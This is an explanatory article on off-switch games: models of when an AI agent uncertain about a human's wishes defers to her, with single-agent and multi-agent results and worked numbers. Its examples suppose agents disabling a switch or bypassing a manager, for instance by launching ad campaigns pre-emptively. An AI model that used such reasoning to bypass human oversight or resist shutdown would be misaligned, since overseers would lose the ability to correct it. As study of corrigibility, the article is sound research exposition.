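# Off-switch games with several AI agents that share uncertainty about a human's wishes

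## Why would one uncertain assistant let a human switch it off?

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of an AI system that can either accept or bypass a human's power to turn it off. AI safety researchers use it to study corrigibility, the willingness of a system to accept human correction, including shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model and was published in the proceedings of an international AI conference in 2017. The original game has one assistant and one human. Later work builds on it by adding more assistants, which may change how each one behaves.

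The off-switch game responds to an old worry. A system with almost any fixed objective will usually achieve more of it by staying on, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game, illustrated this with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. In 2015, Soares and others proposed adjusting the system's objective so that shutdown would make no difference to it. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that approach could at best make the system indifferent between disabling the switch and pressing it. Their own model starts from an agent that aims to benefit the human but does not know exactly what would benefit her.

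### The moves and the payoffs

The agent is considering a single action. The action has some value to the human, u, which is positive if it would leave her better off than doing nothing and negative if it would leave her worse off. The human knows u. The agent does not, and it moves first, with three options:

- It can act, which means carrying out the action without giving the human a chance to stop it. Disabling the off switch is one way of doing this.
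- It can wait (or defer), which means telling the human what it proposes to do and leaving the decision to her.
- It can switch itself off.

If the agent waits, the human either approves the action or switches the agent off. The payoffs are as follows.

| Agent's move | Human would approve | Human would switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Act | u | u |
| Wait | u | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Each cell holds one number because the agent and the human receive the same payoff, which game theorists call a common payoff. Players can have a common payoff without agreeing about what it is, and here they have different information about it.

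The agent represents its uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible values of u. This distribution is called its prior belief before it receives a piece of evidence and its posterior belief afterwards. The agent "prefers" a move only in the sense that the move has the highest expected payoff under its current belief. In these models, an agent is corrigible if waiting has at least as high an expected payoff as either alternative.

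The agent has a reason to wait only if the human's reply depends on u, the action's value. If something unrelated to u, such as lightning, decided whether the agent stayed on, waiting would yield the action's expected value with some probability and zero otherwise. On average, that is never more than the agent could get by choosing the better of acting and switching off.

### Waiting as a source of information

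If the human is perfectly rational, she approves every action that benefits her and stops every action that harms her. The agent therefore loses nothing by asking her first, because she will let it go ahead if the action is good and switch it off if the action is bad, in which case stopping is the better outcome.

In an invented example, an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its action is worth 1 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −2. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8. The agent gains 0.4 by waiting, even though it was fairly confident that the action was good. At 99% confidence, the gain shrinks to 0.02.

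Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that, with a rational human, the agent's incentive to wait equals the smaller of two quantities: the expected harm she would prevent, which is the advantage of waiting over acting, and the expected benefit she would let through, which is the advantage of waiting over switching off. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both whenever the agent assigns some probability to harm and some to benefit. An agent certain of harm could do just as well by switching itself off, and one certain of benefit could do just as well by acting.

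The argument is closely related to a standard theorem in decision theory. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good showed in 1967 that costless evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. This holds because posterior beliefs must average to the prior, a requirement that *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) includes in its definition of information. An agent that ignores the evidence therefore expects the same payoff as before, and an agent that uses it gains whenever the evidence leads to a better choice. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the human's reply, which reveals whether u is positive or negative.

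One condition of Good's theorem, however, is that the agent's choice must not change the probabilities of the facts it is uncertain about. The guarantee can fail in games where the choice does change them. A single agent can easily meet this condition, because asking the human about an action does not change what the action is worth to her.

If an agent is certain of u and the human is perfectly rational, waiting only ties with the agent's best alternative. Any chance of human error makes waiting worse, because the agent expects to learn nothing from the human and might be overruled by mistake. A conventional AI system that takes its objective as given is in this position.

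### A human who makes mistakes

Real people are not perfectly rational, and deferring to them is sometimes a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler alone to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

To study such cases they replace the perfect human with a noisy one, who approves an action of value u with probability

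1 / (1 + exp(−u/β)).

The positive parameter β measures how error-prone the human is. She approves a beneficial action about 73% of the time when u equals β, and about 95% of the time when u is three times β, so she is most likely to err when little is at stake. As β approaches zero she becomes perfectly rational, and as β grows without limit her decision approaches a coin flip.

The agent's belief also needs a definite shape, and the usual choice is a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². The mean is the agent's best estimate of the action's value, and the variance measures how unsure it is of that estimate. Under these assumptions Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved a simple rule. The agent is corrigible exactly when

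|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Inside this range, the agent strictly prefers to wait. At the boundary, waiting is exactly as good as the best alternative. Outside the range, the agent bypasses the human and acts if μ is positive or switches itself off if μ is negative.

The rule becomes less mysterious if one asks what waiting actually changes for an agent that would otherwise act. It changes the outcome only when the human presses the switch. Sometimes she will block a harmful action, which is a saving, and sometimes she will block a beneficial one, which is a loss. Compare a benefit of some size x with a harm of the same size. The formula for the noisy human implies that she is exp(x/β) times as likely to block the harm as to block the benefit. But an agent with a positive mean considers the benefit more probable than the harm, and for a normal distribution the ratio is exp(2μx/σ²). The two ratios cancel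 when 2μ/σ² equals 1/β, or in other words when μ = σ²/(2β). Since this holds for every x at once, savings and losses balance exactly at that point. A higher mean tips the balance towards acting. (The proof by Agrawal and colleagues uses the same symmetry in a different form.)

Uncertainty thus favours waiting because the agent's best guess may be further from the truth, which gives the human more to correct. Human error weakens the case for waiting because it makes each correction less trustworthy. Doubling the standard deviation σ makes the range of means at which the agent waits four times as wide, while doubling the human-error parameter β only halves it.

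When σ = 1 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so an agent with μ = 0.4 should wait and one with μ = 0.6 should act. The values below were calculated numerically from the formulas and are not published figures.

| | μ = 0.4 | μ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Waiting for the noisy human | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Waiting for a perfectly rational human | 0.63 | 0.77 |

If the human never made mistakes, both agents would do much better by waiting. Human error removes most of that advantage for the first agent, and it makes waiting the worse choice for the second. For each agent, the two options now differ by only about 0.03, so a slight change in its estimate can reverse its choice.

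A second theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separates the two influences. For a normally distributed belief, the incentive to wait is σ² times the average sensitivity of the human's approval to u, minus the size of μ times the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. In the example, the first term is about 0.20 for both agents. The second is 0.17 for the agent that waits and 0.23 for the one that acts. The agent that acts is more optimistic, so it expects the human to overrule it less often (38% of the time against 42%), but it expects to lose more each time she does.

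### Other kinds of belief and error

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops two convenient but often unrealistic assumptions, that the agent's belief about u is bell-shaped and that human error follows a simple formula. It allows any belief about u and any pattern of human error that depends on u, and it shows that the agent's choice then depends on five statistics. Three describe the action: the probability that it is beneficial, its average value if it is, and its average value if it is harmful. The other two are the probabilities that the human decides correctly when the action is beneficial and when it is harmful.

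In the earlier example of an action worth 1 or −2, suppose that the human approves the good action 90% of the time and stops the bad one 70% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.72 from good actions she approves, minus 0.12 from bad ones she fails to stop, or 0.6 in total. Acting is worth only 0.4, so the agent waits. If she approved the good action only 60% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.36 and the agent would act. A single overall error rate can hide this difference, because stopping a good action loses 1 while allowing a bad one loses 2.

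Wängberg and colleagues also objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because it described the human by a fixed formula rather than as a player who makes her own choices. They represent an error-prone human as a rational player who sometimes maximises the reverse of her true utility. This lets them look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of players' choices where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A Nash equilibrium need not be the best outcome available to the players.

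Game theorists often assume that the players have common knowledge of the game. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know privately that their instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. Once one student says so in front of everyone, it becomes common knowledge.

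The human can tell the agent something about what she wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she cannot write her preferences down completely and correctly, so some uncertainty remains when the game begins. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model this communication in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. The human expresses preferences, and the agent estimates her utilities from them before choosing its move. The main result still holds. The agent never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, and if she is less than fully rational, it keeps the switch only if it is uncertain.

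Communication in games is often cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as costless, nonbinding and unverifiable. Pressing the off switch is not cheap talk, because it directly determines the payoff. Cheap talk can be informative, though. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant who tells an employer how able she is. If both want her in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, but if she wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim.

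### What the result takes for granted

The model assumes that the agent wants what is good for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. Uncertainty about the human's wishes gives an agent no reason to defer if it does not care about those wishes. The model also assumes that the human knows u, although people often have limited information about what an AI system is about to do.

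Designers also cannot secure deference just by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a designer building an agent for unknown customers, each of whom gives the agent a noisy indication of what she wants. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. An overconfident agent is hard to correct. Exaggerated uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait, but past a certain point it made the agent less useful, and the loss was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose from.

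Finally, once the game begins, the agent can learn about u only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this an important limitation. An agent that could learn about her preferences another way might have an incentive to disable its switch, collect the information, and then decide for itself whether to act.

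## What changes when an assistant expects another one to keep acting?

When a single agent switches itself off, nothing further happens, but with two agents, the other may carry on. Each agent therefore has to consider what its action would add to whatever the other does, which can differ from what the action would be worth alone. Agrawal and colleagues modeled this situation as a game and found that two agents may both bypass the human, even though both are trying to do what she wants and each would have waited for her if the other had been off.

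### The game with two agents

In the main example, two agents each control one of a firm's possible advertising campaigns, and a single marketing manager oversees both agents. An agent can launch its campaign without asking, leave the decision to the manager, or scrap the campaign for good. The agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate.

The value to the human is u₁ if only agent 1's action goes ahead, u₂ if only agent 2's does, and 0 if neither does. If both go ahead, the value is f(u₁, u₂), where f is a rule for combining the two values. The rule might be a simple sum, or it might account for actions that reinforce or interfere with each other.

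An agent that acts or switches off settles its own part of the outcome. An agent that waits leaves its part to the human:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | Both actions | Human picks: only 1, or both | Only 1 |
| Agent 1 waits | Human picks: only 2, or both | Human picks: neither, only 1, only 2, or both | Human picks: neither, or only 1 |
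| Agent 1 switches off | Only 2 | Human picks: neither, or only 2 | Neither |

The human's choices are noisy, as before. She chooses among up to four outcomes, picking one worth v with probability proportional to exp(v/β). When she has only two outcomes and one is worth 0, this is the same formula as in the one-agent game.

All the players again share the same payoff, but each agent has its own beliefs about u₁ and u₂. These beliefs are common knowledge. Agent 1 therefore knows how agent 2 rates both campaigns and can use this to predict what agent 2 will do, but it does not revise its own estimates in response.

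Agrawal and colleagues then define corrigibility for individual agents and for groups. An agent is individually corrigible if it weakly prefers to wait (waiting is at least as good as the alternatives) when every other agent is switched off, which reduces the game to the one-agent version. A group is corrigible if all agents waiting is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no agent randomises, and if each agent weakly prefers to wait in every pure equilibrium.

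The second condition matters because a game can have several equilibria. For some beliefs that Agrawal and colleagues plot, the same game has one equilibrium in which both agents wait and another in which both act. The agents are then not group corrigible, because nothing in the game ensures that they will both wait.

### Why waiting survives when values add up

Suppose first that the two actions do not affect each other, so f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂. Campaigns for unrelated products in different countries might fit this case. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the group is then corrigible exactly when each agent is individually corrigible.

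The proof depends on what the human does when both agents wait. She then chooses among four outcomes. Her formula gives the outcome with both actions a weight of exp((u₁ + u₂)/β), which equals exp(u₁/β) multiplied by exp(u₂/β). The four probabilities are therefore the same as if she had made two separate yes-or-no decisions, one for each action, so her chance of approving agent 1's action does not depend on agent 2's action.

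To write agent 1's expected payoffs, let μ₁ and μ₂ be the values it expects from the two actions. Let w₁ be the value it expects if the human decides only on agent 1's action, and w₂ the value it expects if she decides only on agent 2's action.

| | Agent 1 acts | Agent 1 waits | Agent 1 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 acts | μ₁ + μ₂ | w₁ + μ₂ | μ₂ |
| Agent 2 waits | μ₁ + w₂ | w₁ + w₂ | w₂ |
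| Agent 2 switches off | μ₁ | w₁ | 0 |

Agent 2's choice adds the same amount to every entry in a row, so it cannot change which of agent 1's moves is best. If agent 1 would wait if it were alone, it will also wait when agent 2 acts and when agent 2 waits. For example, with μ₁ = 0.4, σ = 1 and β = 1, agent 1 gains about 0.03 by waiting rather than acting in all three rows. The same holds for agent 2, so both waiting is an equilibrium. If both strictly prefer to wait when alone, it is the only pure equilibrium.

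The result holds for any number of agents, and their beliefs need not be bell-shaped. It also holds in the other direction, so an agent that would bypass the human when alone will still do so alongside other agents.

### What an action adds

The value of two actions together often differs from the sum of their separate values. Two campaigns may compete for the same customers, or each may make the other more effective. Agrawal and colleagues analyse such cases by asking what agent 1 should do if agent 2 acts.

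Agent 2's action will then go ahead in any case. If agent 1 also acts, the result is worth f(u₁, u₂). If it switches off, the result is worth u₂. If it waits, the human chooses between these two outcomes. Now subtract u₂ from everything. Acting is worth

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂,

switching off is worth 0, and waiting lets the human choose between z and 0. The subtraction does not affect her choice, because her probabilities depend only on the difference between the two outcomes. What remains is the original one-agent game with z in place of u.

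The quantity z is agent 1's marginal contribution, which is the value of both agents acting minus the value of agent 2 acting alone. If agent 2 acts, agent 1 weakly prefers to wait exactly when it would do so in a one-agent game where its action was worth z. Agrawal and colleagues call this the marginal contribution principle. If agent 1's belief about z is a normal distribution, the earlier threshold applies, so agent 1 weakly prefers to wait only if the absolute value of the mean of z is at most the variance of z divided by 2β.

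In the simplest example, the two actions together are worth a fixed amount c more than the sum of their separate values, so f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂ + c. Agent 1's marginal contribution when agent 2 acts is u₁ + c. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the threshold is again 0.5, so agent 1 would wait if it were alone and had μ₁ = 0.4. If c = 0.15 and agent 2 acts, agent 1's expected contribution is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, which exceeds the threshold, so it acts too. If agent 2 also expects 0.4 from its own action, the same reasoning applies to it, and both acting is an equilibrium.

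This failure can occur even when the two agents have identical beliefs about both actions, because Agent 1's opinion of u₂ does not affect the calculation. Each agent acts because its action is worth more when the other acts too.

The bonus also shifts the range of beliefs at which an agent waits but doesn't narrow it. When agent 2 acts, agent 1 waits if μ₁ is between −0.65 and 0.35, instead of between −0.5 and 0.5. Some optimistic agents therefore act instead of waiting, and some pessimistic agents wait instead of switching themselves off. If the actions interfere with each other, the range shifts the other way, so a second agent can make the first more willing to defer. With c = −0.15, an agent with μ₁ = 0.6 would act alone but waits if the other agent acts, because its expected contribution is only 0.45.

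Weighted sums are more complicated. If f(u₁, u₂) = αu₁ + γu₂, agent 1's marginal contribution is αu₁ + (γ − 1)u₂. Provided that its beliefs about u₁ and u₂ are normal and independent, agent 1 weakly prefers to wait when agent 2 acts if

|αμ₁ + (γ − 1)μ₂| ≤ (α²σ₁² + (γ − 1)²σ₂²) / (2β).

When values are additive, γ equals 1 and every term involving agent 2 disappears. Otherwise, agent 1's willingness to wait depends partly on its opinion of agent 2's action. An agent could therefore be modest about its own action and still bypass the human because it thinks badly of the other agent's action.

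Agrawal and colleagues set aside actions that have value only in combination, such as turning two keys at once. They state in a footnote that individually corrigible agents cannot fail as a group in this case, and they reserve the full proof for an extended version. Their principle seems to imply otherwise. If turning one key is certain to be worth 0, each agent is individually corrigible, because all its moves tie when the other is off. But if both agents expect 0.6 from turning the two keys together, with σ = 1 and β = 1, then when agent 2 acts, agent 1 expects 0.60 from acting and only 0.57 from waiting, so both acting is an equilibrium. The proof may rest on a narrower definition of individual corrigibility than the published one.

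### Two advertising campaigns

In the advertising example, running both campaigns is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, because the firm then gives 40% of its budget to campaign 1 and 60% to campaign 2. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign, with a mean of 0.48, and pessimistic about the other, with a mean of −0.48. All variances and β equal 1.

Agrawal and colleagues calculated the expected payoffs below. The first number in each cell is agent 1's estimate of the common payoff and the second is agent 2's.

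| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is narrowly corrigible when the other is switched off, since waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48. But in the only pure equilibrium, both agents launch their campaigns without asking.

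One can reach this result by ruling out moves one at a time:

1. Agent 2 will not switch itself off, because waiting is better for it whatever agent 1 does.
2. Agent 1 knows this, so it only has to consider what happens if agent 2 acts or waits. Acting is agent 1's best move in both cases (−0.10 against −0.18, and 0.41 against 0.39).
3. Agent 2 can work this out too. It would have waited if agent 1 had waited, but it expects agent 1 to act, and then acting is worth 0.10 to it and waiting only 0.03.

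The argument also excludes equilibria in which the agents randomise. But it requires each agent to know the other's beliefs and to trust the other to reason correctly, and its second step depends on a difference of only about 0.02.

Both agents expect acting together to be worse than waiting together. Agent 1 expects −0.10 if both act and 0.39 if both wait, while agent 2 expects 0.10 and 0.40. Both think the manager's oversight has some value. They don't both wait because agent 1 would gain a little by acting if agent 2 waited, and neither agent can commit to waiting.

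Agrawal and colleagues explain the agents' behaviour as pre-emption. If an agent waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to be harmful. The agent can remove that option by launching its own campaign. For instance, if campaign 2 is going ahead, agent 1 expects a loss of 0.48 from campaign 2 alone but only 0.10 if both run, because its own launch diverts 40% of the budget from campaign 2, which it considers bad.

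Pre-emption gives agent 1 a reason to run its campaign, but only partly explains why it stops asking the manager first. When campaign 2 is running, launching adds an expected 0.38, less than the 0.48 agent 1 expects from its campaign alone, when it would wait. The marginal contribution principle explains the rest. Campaign 2 runs either way, so the manager is deciding only where 40% of the budget goes. This lowers the variance of agent 1's contribution from 1 to 0.32 and the threshold for waiting from 0.5 to 0.16, which is below 0.38. With less at stake, the manager is more likely to choose wrongly, and agent 1 has less to gain from asking her.

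Both effects give agent 2 more reason to act. Its launch would divert 60% of the budget from campaign 1, so its expected contribution rises to about 0.58 while its threshold falls to 0.36.

The same formula gives the amount of disagreement the example needs. When agent 2 acts, agent 1 would still wait if it rated campaign 2 anywhere from 0.08 to 0.88. When agent 1 acts, agent 2 would wait if it rated campaign 1 anywhere from −0.12 to 1.08. Agent 1 therefore needs only mild pessimism about campaign 2 to act, but agent 2 must expect campaign 1 to do some harm. The agents cannot exchange evidence in this game, though doing so might have brought their estimates closer together.

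### How much depends on the human's mistakes?

All the failures in this model come from human error. Agrawal and colleagues note that if the human is perfectly rational and the agents know every value, waiting is never worse than another move. The same is true when the agents are uncertain. An agent that waits leaves the human every outcome the agent could have brought about by acting or switching off, and a human who always picks the best outcome never does worse with more options. Since this holds for every possible pair of values, it also holds on average under any belief, so every group would be corrigible if the human were perfectly rational.

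In the advertising example, each agent would wait for an imperfect manager when alone, as long as β is no higher than about 1.04. As a pair, they tolerate less error from the manager. Both agents acting is an equilibrium only if β is above 0.625, because below that level agent 2 prefers to wait even if agent 1 acts. A moderate improvement in the manager's judgement would therefore remove the published equilibrium, though agent 1 might still act.

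The human in this model still follows a fixed formula, as in the original game, so she cannot adapt to the agents. A real manager who saw one campaign launch without permission might stop the other to protect the budget, or take more care over her next decision. She might also announce in advance how she would respond. The game leaves out these possibilities, any of which could change what the agents expect to gain by acting.

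Her formula also becomes less plausible as more agents wait. One waiting agent gives her two outcomes to choose from, two give her four, and three give her eight. Suppose β = 1 and one outcome is worth 1 while the others are worth 0. She picks the good outcome 73% of the time from two, 48% from four and 28% from eight. This does no harm when values add up, because each new agent also adds good outcomes. In other cases it can make an agent bypass her for the odd reason that she has more outcomes to choose from.

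Suppose agent 1 can publish a web page and agent 2 can take it down. Agent 1 thinks there is a 70% chance that the page is worth 1 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −1. Taking the page down returns the value to 0, and agent 2's action does nothing if there is no page. If agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects 0.43 from waiting and 0.40 from acting, so it waits. If agent 2 is on and waiting, agent 1 expects only 0.30 from waiting and 0.43 from acting, so it publishes the page.

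Waiting has become less valuable here because three of the four outcomes the human can choose amount to having no page. The formula counts these three separately, which makes her more likely to end up without a page even when it would be good. A real person would probably not reject a useful page more often just because there were three ways to reject it. Agent 1's decision to publish also takes no real control away from her, since she can still tell agent 2 to take the page down. But the group is incorrigible under the published definition, which depends on each agent's move rather than on what the human can still prevent.

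The formula also implies that when values add up, a second decision never distracts the human from the first, which may be too optimistic. Suppose she picks the best outcome except when she picks at random, which happens 20% of the time with two outcomes and 40% of the time with four. Each agent expects 0.4 from its action, with σ = 1, and the values add up. An agent alone would wait, because it expects 0.54 from waiting and 0.40 from acting. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.94 from acting and 0.92 from waiting, so it acts and leaves the human with one decision instead of two. Agent 2 then prefers to wait. The theorem about additive values therefore depends on how the human makes mistakes, and it can fail if her attention is limited.

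### How common is the failure?

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because even a slight departure from it can break the guarantee. But a slight departure affects only agents that were already close to the threshold. In the constant-shift example, a bonus of 0.15 changes the behaviour of agents with μ₁ between 0.35 and 0.5, which is 15% of the range in which an agent on its own would wait. A bonus of 0.01 would affect 1% of that range. A designer who can make the agents' actions nearly independent should therefore expect failures to be rare, unless the agents' beliefs cluster near the threshold.

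Agrawal and colleagues' theorem about non-additive values is also modest. It shows that, for some combining rules and some beliefs, each agent is individually corrigible but waiting together is not the only equilibrium. They go further in a footnote, where they call failure "the norm". They report finding it across many rules, including weighted sums, rules that take the larger or smaller of the two values, and rules that make the joint value more or less than the sum. Their published plots of failure cover only the 40/60 weighted sum, and they promise the others in an extended version. An earlier version of the paper contains additional proofs but not those plots.

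Even a complete set of plots would show only which beliefs lead to failure, not how often real agents hold them. Anderson (2026), who works at the same foundation as Hammond, cites the result in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* for the claim that a group of corrigible agents need not be corrigible itself. The theorem does support that claim.

The type of failure also differs. In one of the plots for the 40/60 split, no agent acts in any equilibrium. Where the group fails, one or both agents usually switch themselves off, probably because an agent that expects its action to be harmful avoids giving an error-prone human another chance to approve it. Switching off still takes a decision away from her, since she can no longer run a campaign that its agent has scrapped, but it doesn't leave her with a campaign she wanted to stop.

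For some beliefs in that plot, no pure equilibrium exists. A group with these beliefs is not corrigible, because waiting together is not an equilibrium. It does not meet the definition of incorrigible either, because that requires a pure equilibrium in which some agent strictly prefers not to wait. The definitions do not cover what agents would do if they randomised.

### An earlier model with a different kind of error

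Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had already studied two agents and one human in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*. In their model, each agent chooses between two actions or asks the human to choose for it. The human picks the better action with probability p and the worse one otherwise. They call a pair of agents corrigible only if the game's sole equilibrium is for both to ask. They also studied a defender facing an adversary that does not know about the human. The defender asks a perfectly reliable human who shares its aims whenever it has any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs. It never strictly prefers to ask a human who chooses by coin flip.

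When two agents can both ask the human, and each has a best move regardless of what the other does, the pair becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes more reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues then made the agents unsure whether they were in a game of that kind or in one like rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends entirely on the other player. For some beliefs, an agent asked more often as the human became less reliable. The researchers call this counterintuitive and do not give a mechanism. It may happen because the agents randomise in equilibrium. Each agent's probabilities then have to keep the other indifferent between its moves, so a less reliable human can change an agent's behaviour in unexpected ways. The payoffs are also hard to interpret. The agents' interests conflict in the second game, and whenever one gets its best payoff of 4, the other gets its worst payoff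 of 1. But if both ask a human who chooses well, each gets 4 in the model, which no combination of actions in that game could produce.

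## Does pooling information make agents more or less willing to defer?

If the two advertising agents could share their evidence, they might stop disagreeing about the campaigns, but it is less clear that they would go back to waiting for the manager. Agrawal and colleagues do not settle how sharing information would affect corrigibility.

In the simplest case, several agents have each learned something about u, the value of a single action to the human, and one of them can carry out the action. Before it chooses, the agents pool their information by combining all their evidence into one shared belief. They report honestly and have a common prior, so the same evidence would lead them to the same beliefs. After pooling, the group behaves like one better-informed agent, whichever of them chooses. The human knows u, as before, and no agent has yet seen her approve or stop anything.

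Unless a source is named, the calculations below combine the threshold that Agrawal and colleagues proved with the standard rules for updating normally distributed beliefs, and are not published results.

### How the evidence adds up

Suppose that the agents' prior for u is normal, with mean m and variance τ². Each of n agents then receives a signal, which is u plus an error of its own. The errors are normal and independent, with mean 0 and variance s². The pooled belief is then also normal, with variance

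σ² = 1 / (1/τ² + n/s²)

and mean

μ = σ² × (m/τ² + (x₁ + … + xₙ)/s²),

where x₁ to xₙ are the signals. The mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the signals, in which more precise information gets more weight.

The variance σ² falls with every agent that joins, whatever the signals are. The group waits only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), so the range of estimates at which it waits shrinks too. With s² = 1, β = 1 and a flat prior (τ² so large that the prior carries no weight), the limit on |μ| is 0.5 for one agent, 0.25 for two and 0.05 for ten.

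That might seem to settle the question, but pooling changes the estimate as well as the limit. Dividing both sides of the rule by σ² shows the combined effect. The group waits exactly when

|m/τ² + (x₁ + … + xₙ)/s²| ≤ 1/(2β).

The right-hand side now depends only on the human. The left-hand side adds up the evidence from the prior and from each signal. Evidence that the action is good raises the total, and evidence that it is bad lowers it. The group waits as long as the total stays close enough to zero. Pooling similar evidence therefore tends to move the total past the limit, while pooling conflicting evidence can bring it back within the limit.

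For example, take two agents with a flat prior, s² = 1 and β = 1, so that the limit on the total is 0.5. If each has a signal of 0.4, either would wait alone, but together their total is 0.8, so they act. In terms of the original rule, the pooled estimate is still 0.4, but the limit has dropped to 0.25. The action looks no better to either agent than before, but each now knows that an independent source gave the same answer, which leaves less for the human to correct.

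Now suppose the signals are 0.8 and −0.6. Alone, the first agent would act and the second would switch itself off. Together, their signals total 0.2, which gives a pooled estimate of 0.1. This is within the limit, which is again 0.25, so they wait. With pooling, they defer to the human on a decision that either agent would have made without her.

Neither effect depends on bell-shaped beliefs. Suppose, as before, that an action is worth either 1 or −2, and that the human approves it 90% of the time if it is good and stops it 70% of the time if it is bad. By Wängberg and colleagues' formula, an agent should wait when it puts the probability that the action is good between 40% and about 93%. If two agents start at 50% and independent evidence brings each to 80%, each would wait if it were alone, but pooling their evidence gives 94%, so together they would act. If the evidence instead brought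 one agent to 95% and the other to 20%, the first would act alone and the second would switch itself off, but pooling their evidence gives 83%, so together they would wait.

In this example, pooling can also make an agent less certain. The agent at 95% has a variance of about 0.43, and pooling with its doubtful peer raises this to about 1.29. This could not happen with normally distributed beliefs, where more evidence always reduces the variance, even when the evidence is surprising.

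### How often a larger group waits

Whether pooling makes waiting more or less common overall depends on how often agents' evidence agrees. Suppose that the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, so the action is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and that s² = 1. The probability that a pooled group of n agents will wait, before anyone has seen a signal, is

2Φ(1 / (2β√(n(n + 1)))) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This gives the following chances of waiting.

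| Agents pooling their evidence | Error-prone human (β = 1) | Fairly reliable human (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 96% |
| 4 | 9% | 74% |
| 9 | 4% | 40% |

In the remaining cases, the group is equally likely to act and to switch itself off. Signals that agree outnumber signals that conflict, because all of them are about the same u, though conflicting signals sometimes bring a group back to waiting. If u is 0.1, each new agent adds 0.1 to the running total on average and the errors tend to cancel out, so the total drifts away from zero while the limit stays fixed.

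With a more reliable human, this takes more agents. With s² = 1 and an action worth 0.1, the expected total reaches the limit at 5 agents if β = 1, at 50 if β = 0.1 and at 500 if β = 0.01. Every such group keeps waiting only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then the agents gain less from asking her as they pool more signals. If the pooled estimate is 0.4 and rests on one signal, waiting for a perfect human gains 0.23 over acting. With ten signals behind the same estimate the gain is 0.016, and with a hundred it is less than a millionth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same pattern in their plots for a single agent, where the incentive to wait goes to zero as the variance does. Their model assumes that asking has no downside. If it had any, such as taking a minute of the human's time, a large enough group would stop asking even a human who never makes mistakes.

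An exception arises when the prior is strongly favourable. Some information can then make an agent more willing to defer, though further information eventually has the opposite effect. If the prior mean is 0.6, with τ² = 1, s² = 1 and β = 1, an agent with no evidence always acts. One signal gives it a 20% chance of waiting, since the evidence may raise doubts, and a second signal lowers that chance to 12%.

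### When the agents make the same mistakes

So far we have assumed that each agent's error is independent of the others'. Several copies of one model, or agents that have all read the same misleading document, would have correlated errors, so when one overestimates the action's value, the others probably do too.

Suppose that four agents have signals with an error variance of 1 and that the correlation between any two errors is 0.5. One can think of each error as having a shared part with variance 0.5 and a private part with variance 0.5. Averaging four signals divides the variance of the private part by four but leaves the shared part untouched. With a flat prior, the true variance of the pooled belief is therefore

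0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625.

Agents that assume independence will calculate 0.25 instead. If β = 1, they will wait only when the pooled estimate is at most 0.125, although the correct limit is 0.3125. At a pooled estimate of 0.2, they act when they should wait, because they calculate that asking the human would lower the expected payoff by about 0.03, when it would actually raise it by about 0.045.

These four signals carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Adding more agents helps only slightly, because even an unlimited number would carry only as much information as two independent signals. A group that accounted for this would never become certain, and its limit for waiting would never fall below 0.25. If it instead treated the signals as independent, it would grow more confident with every added copy.

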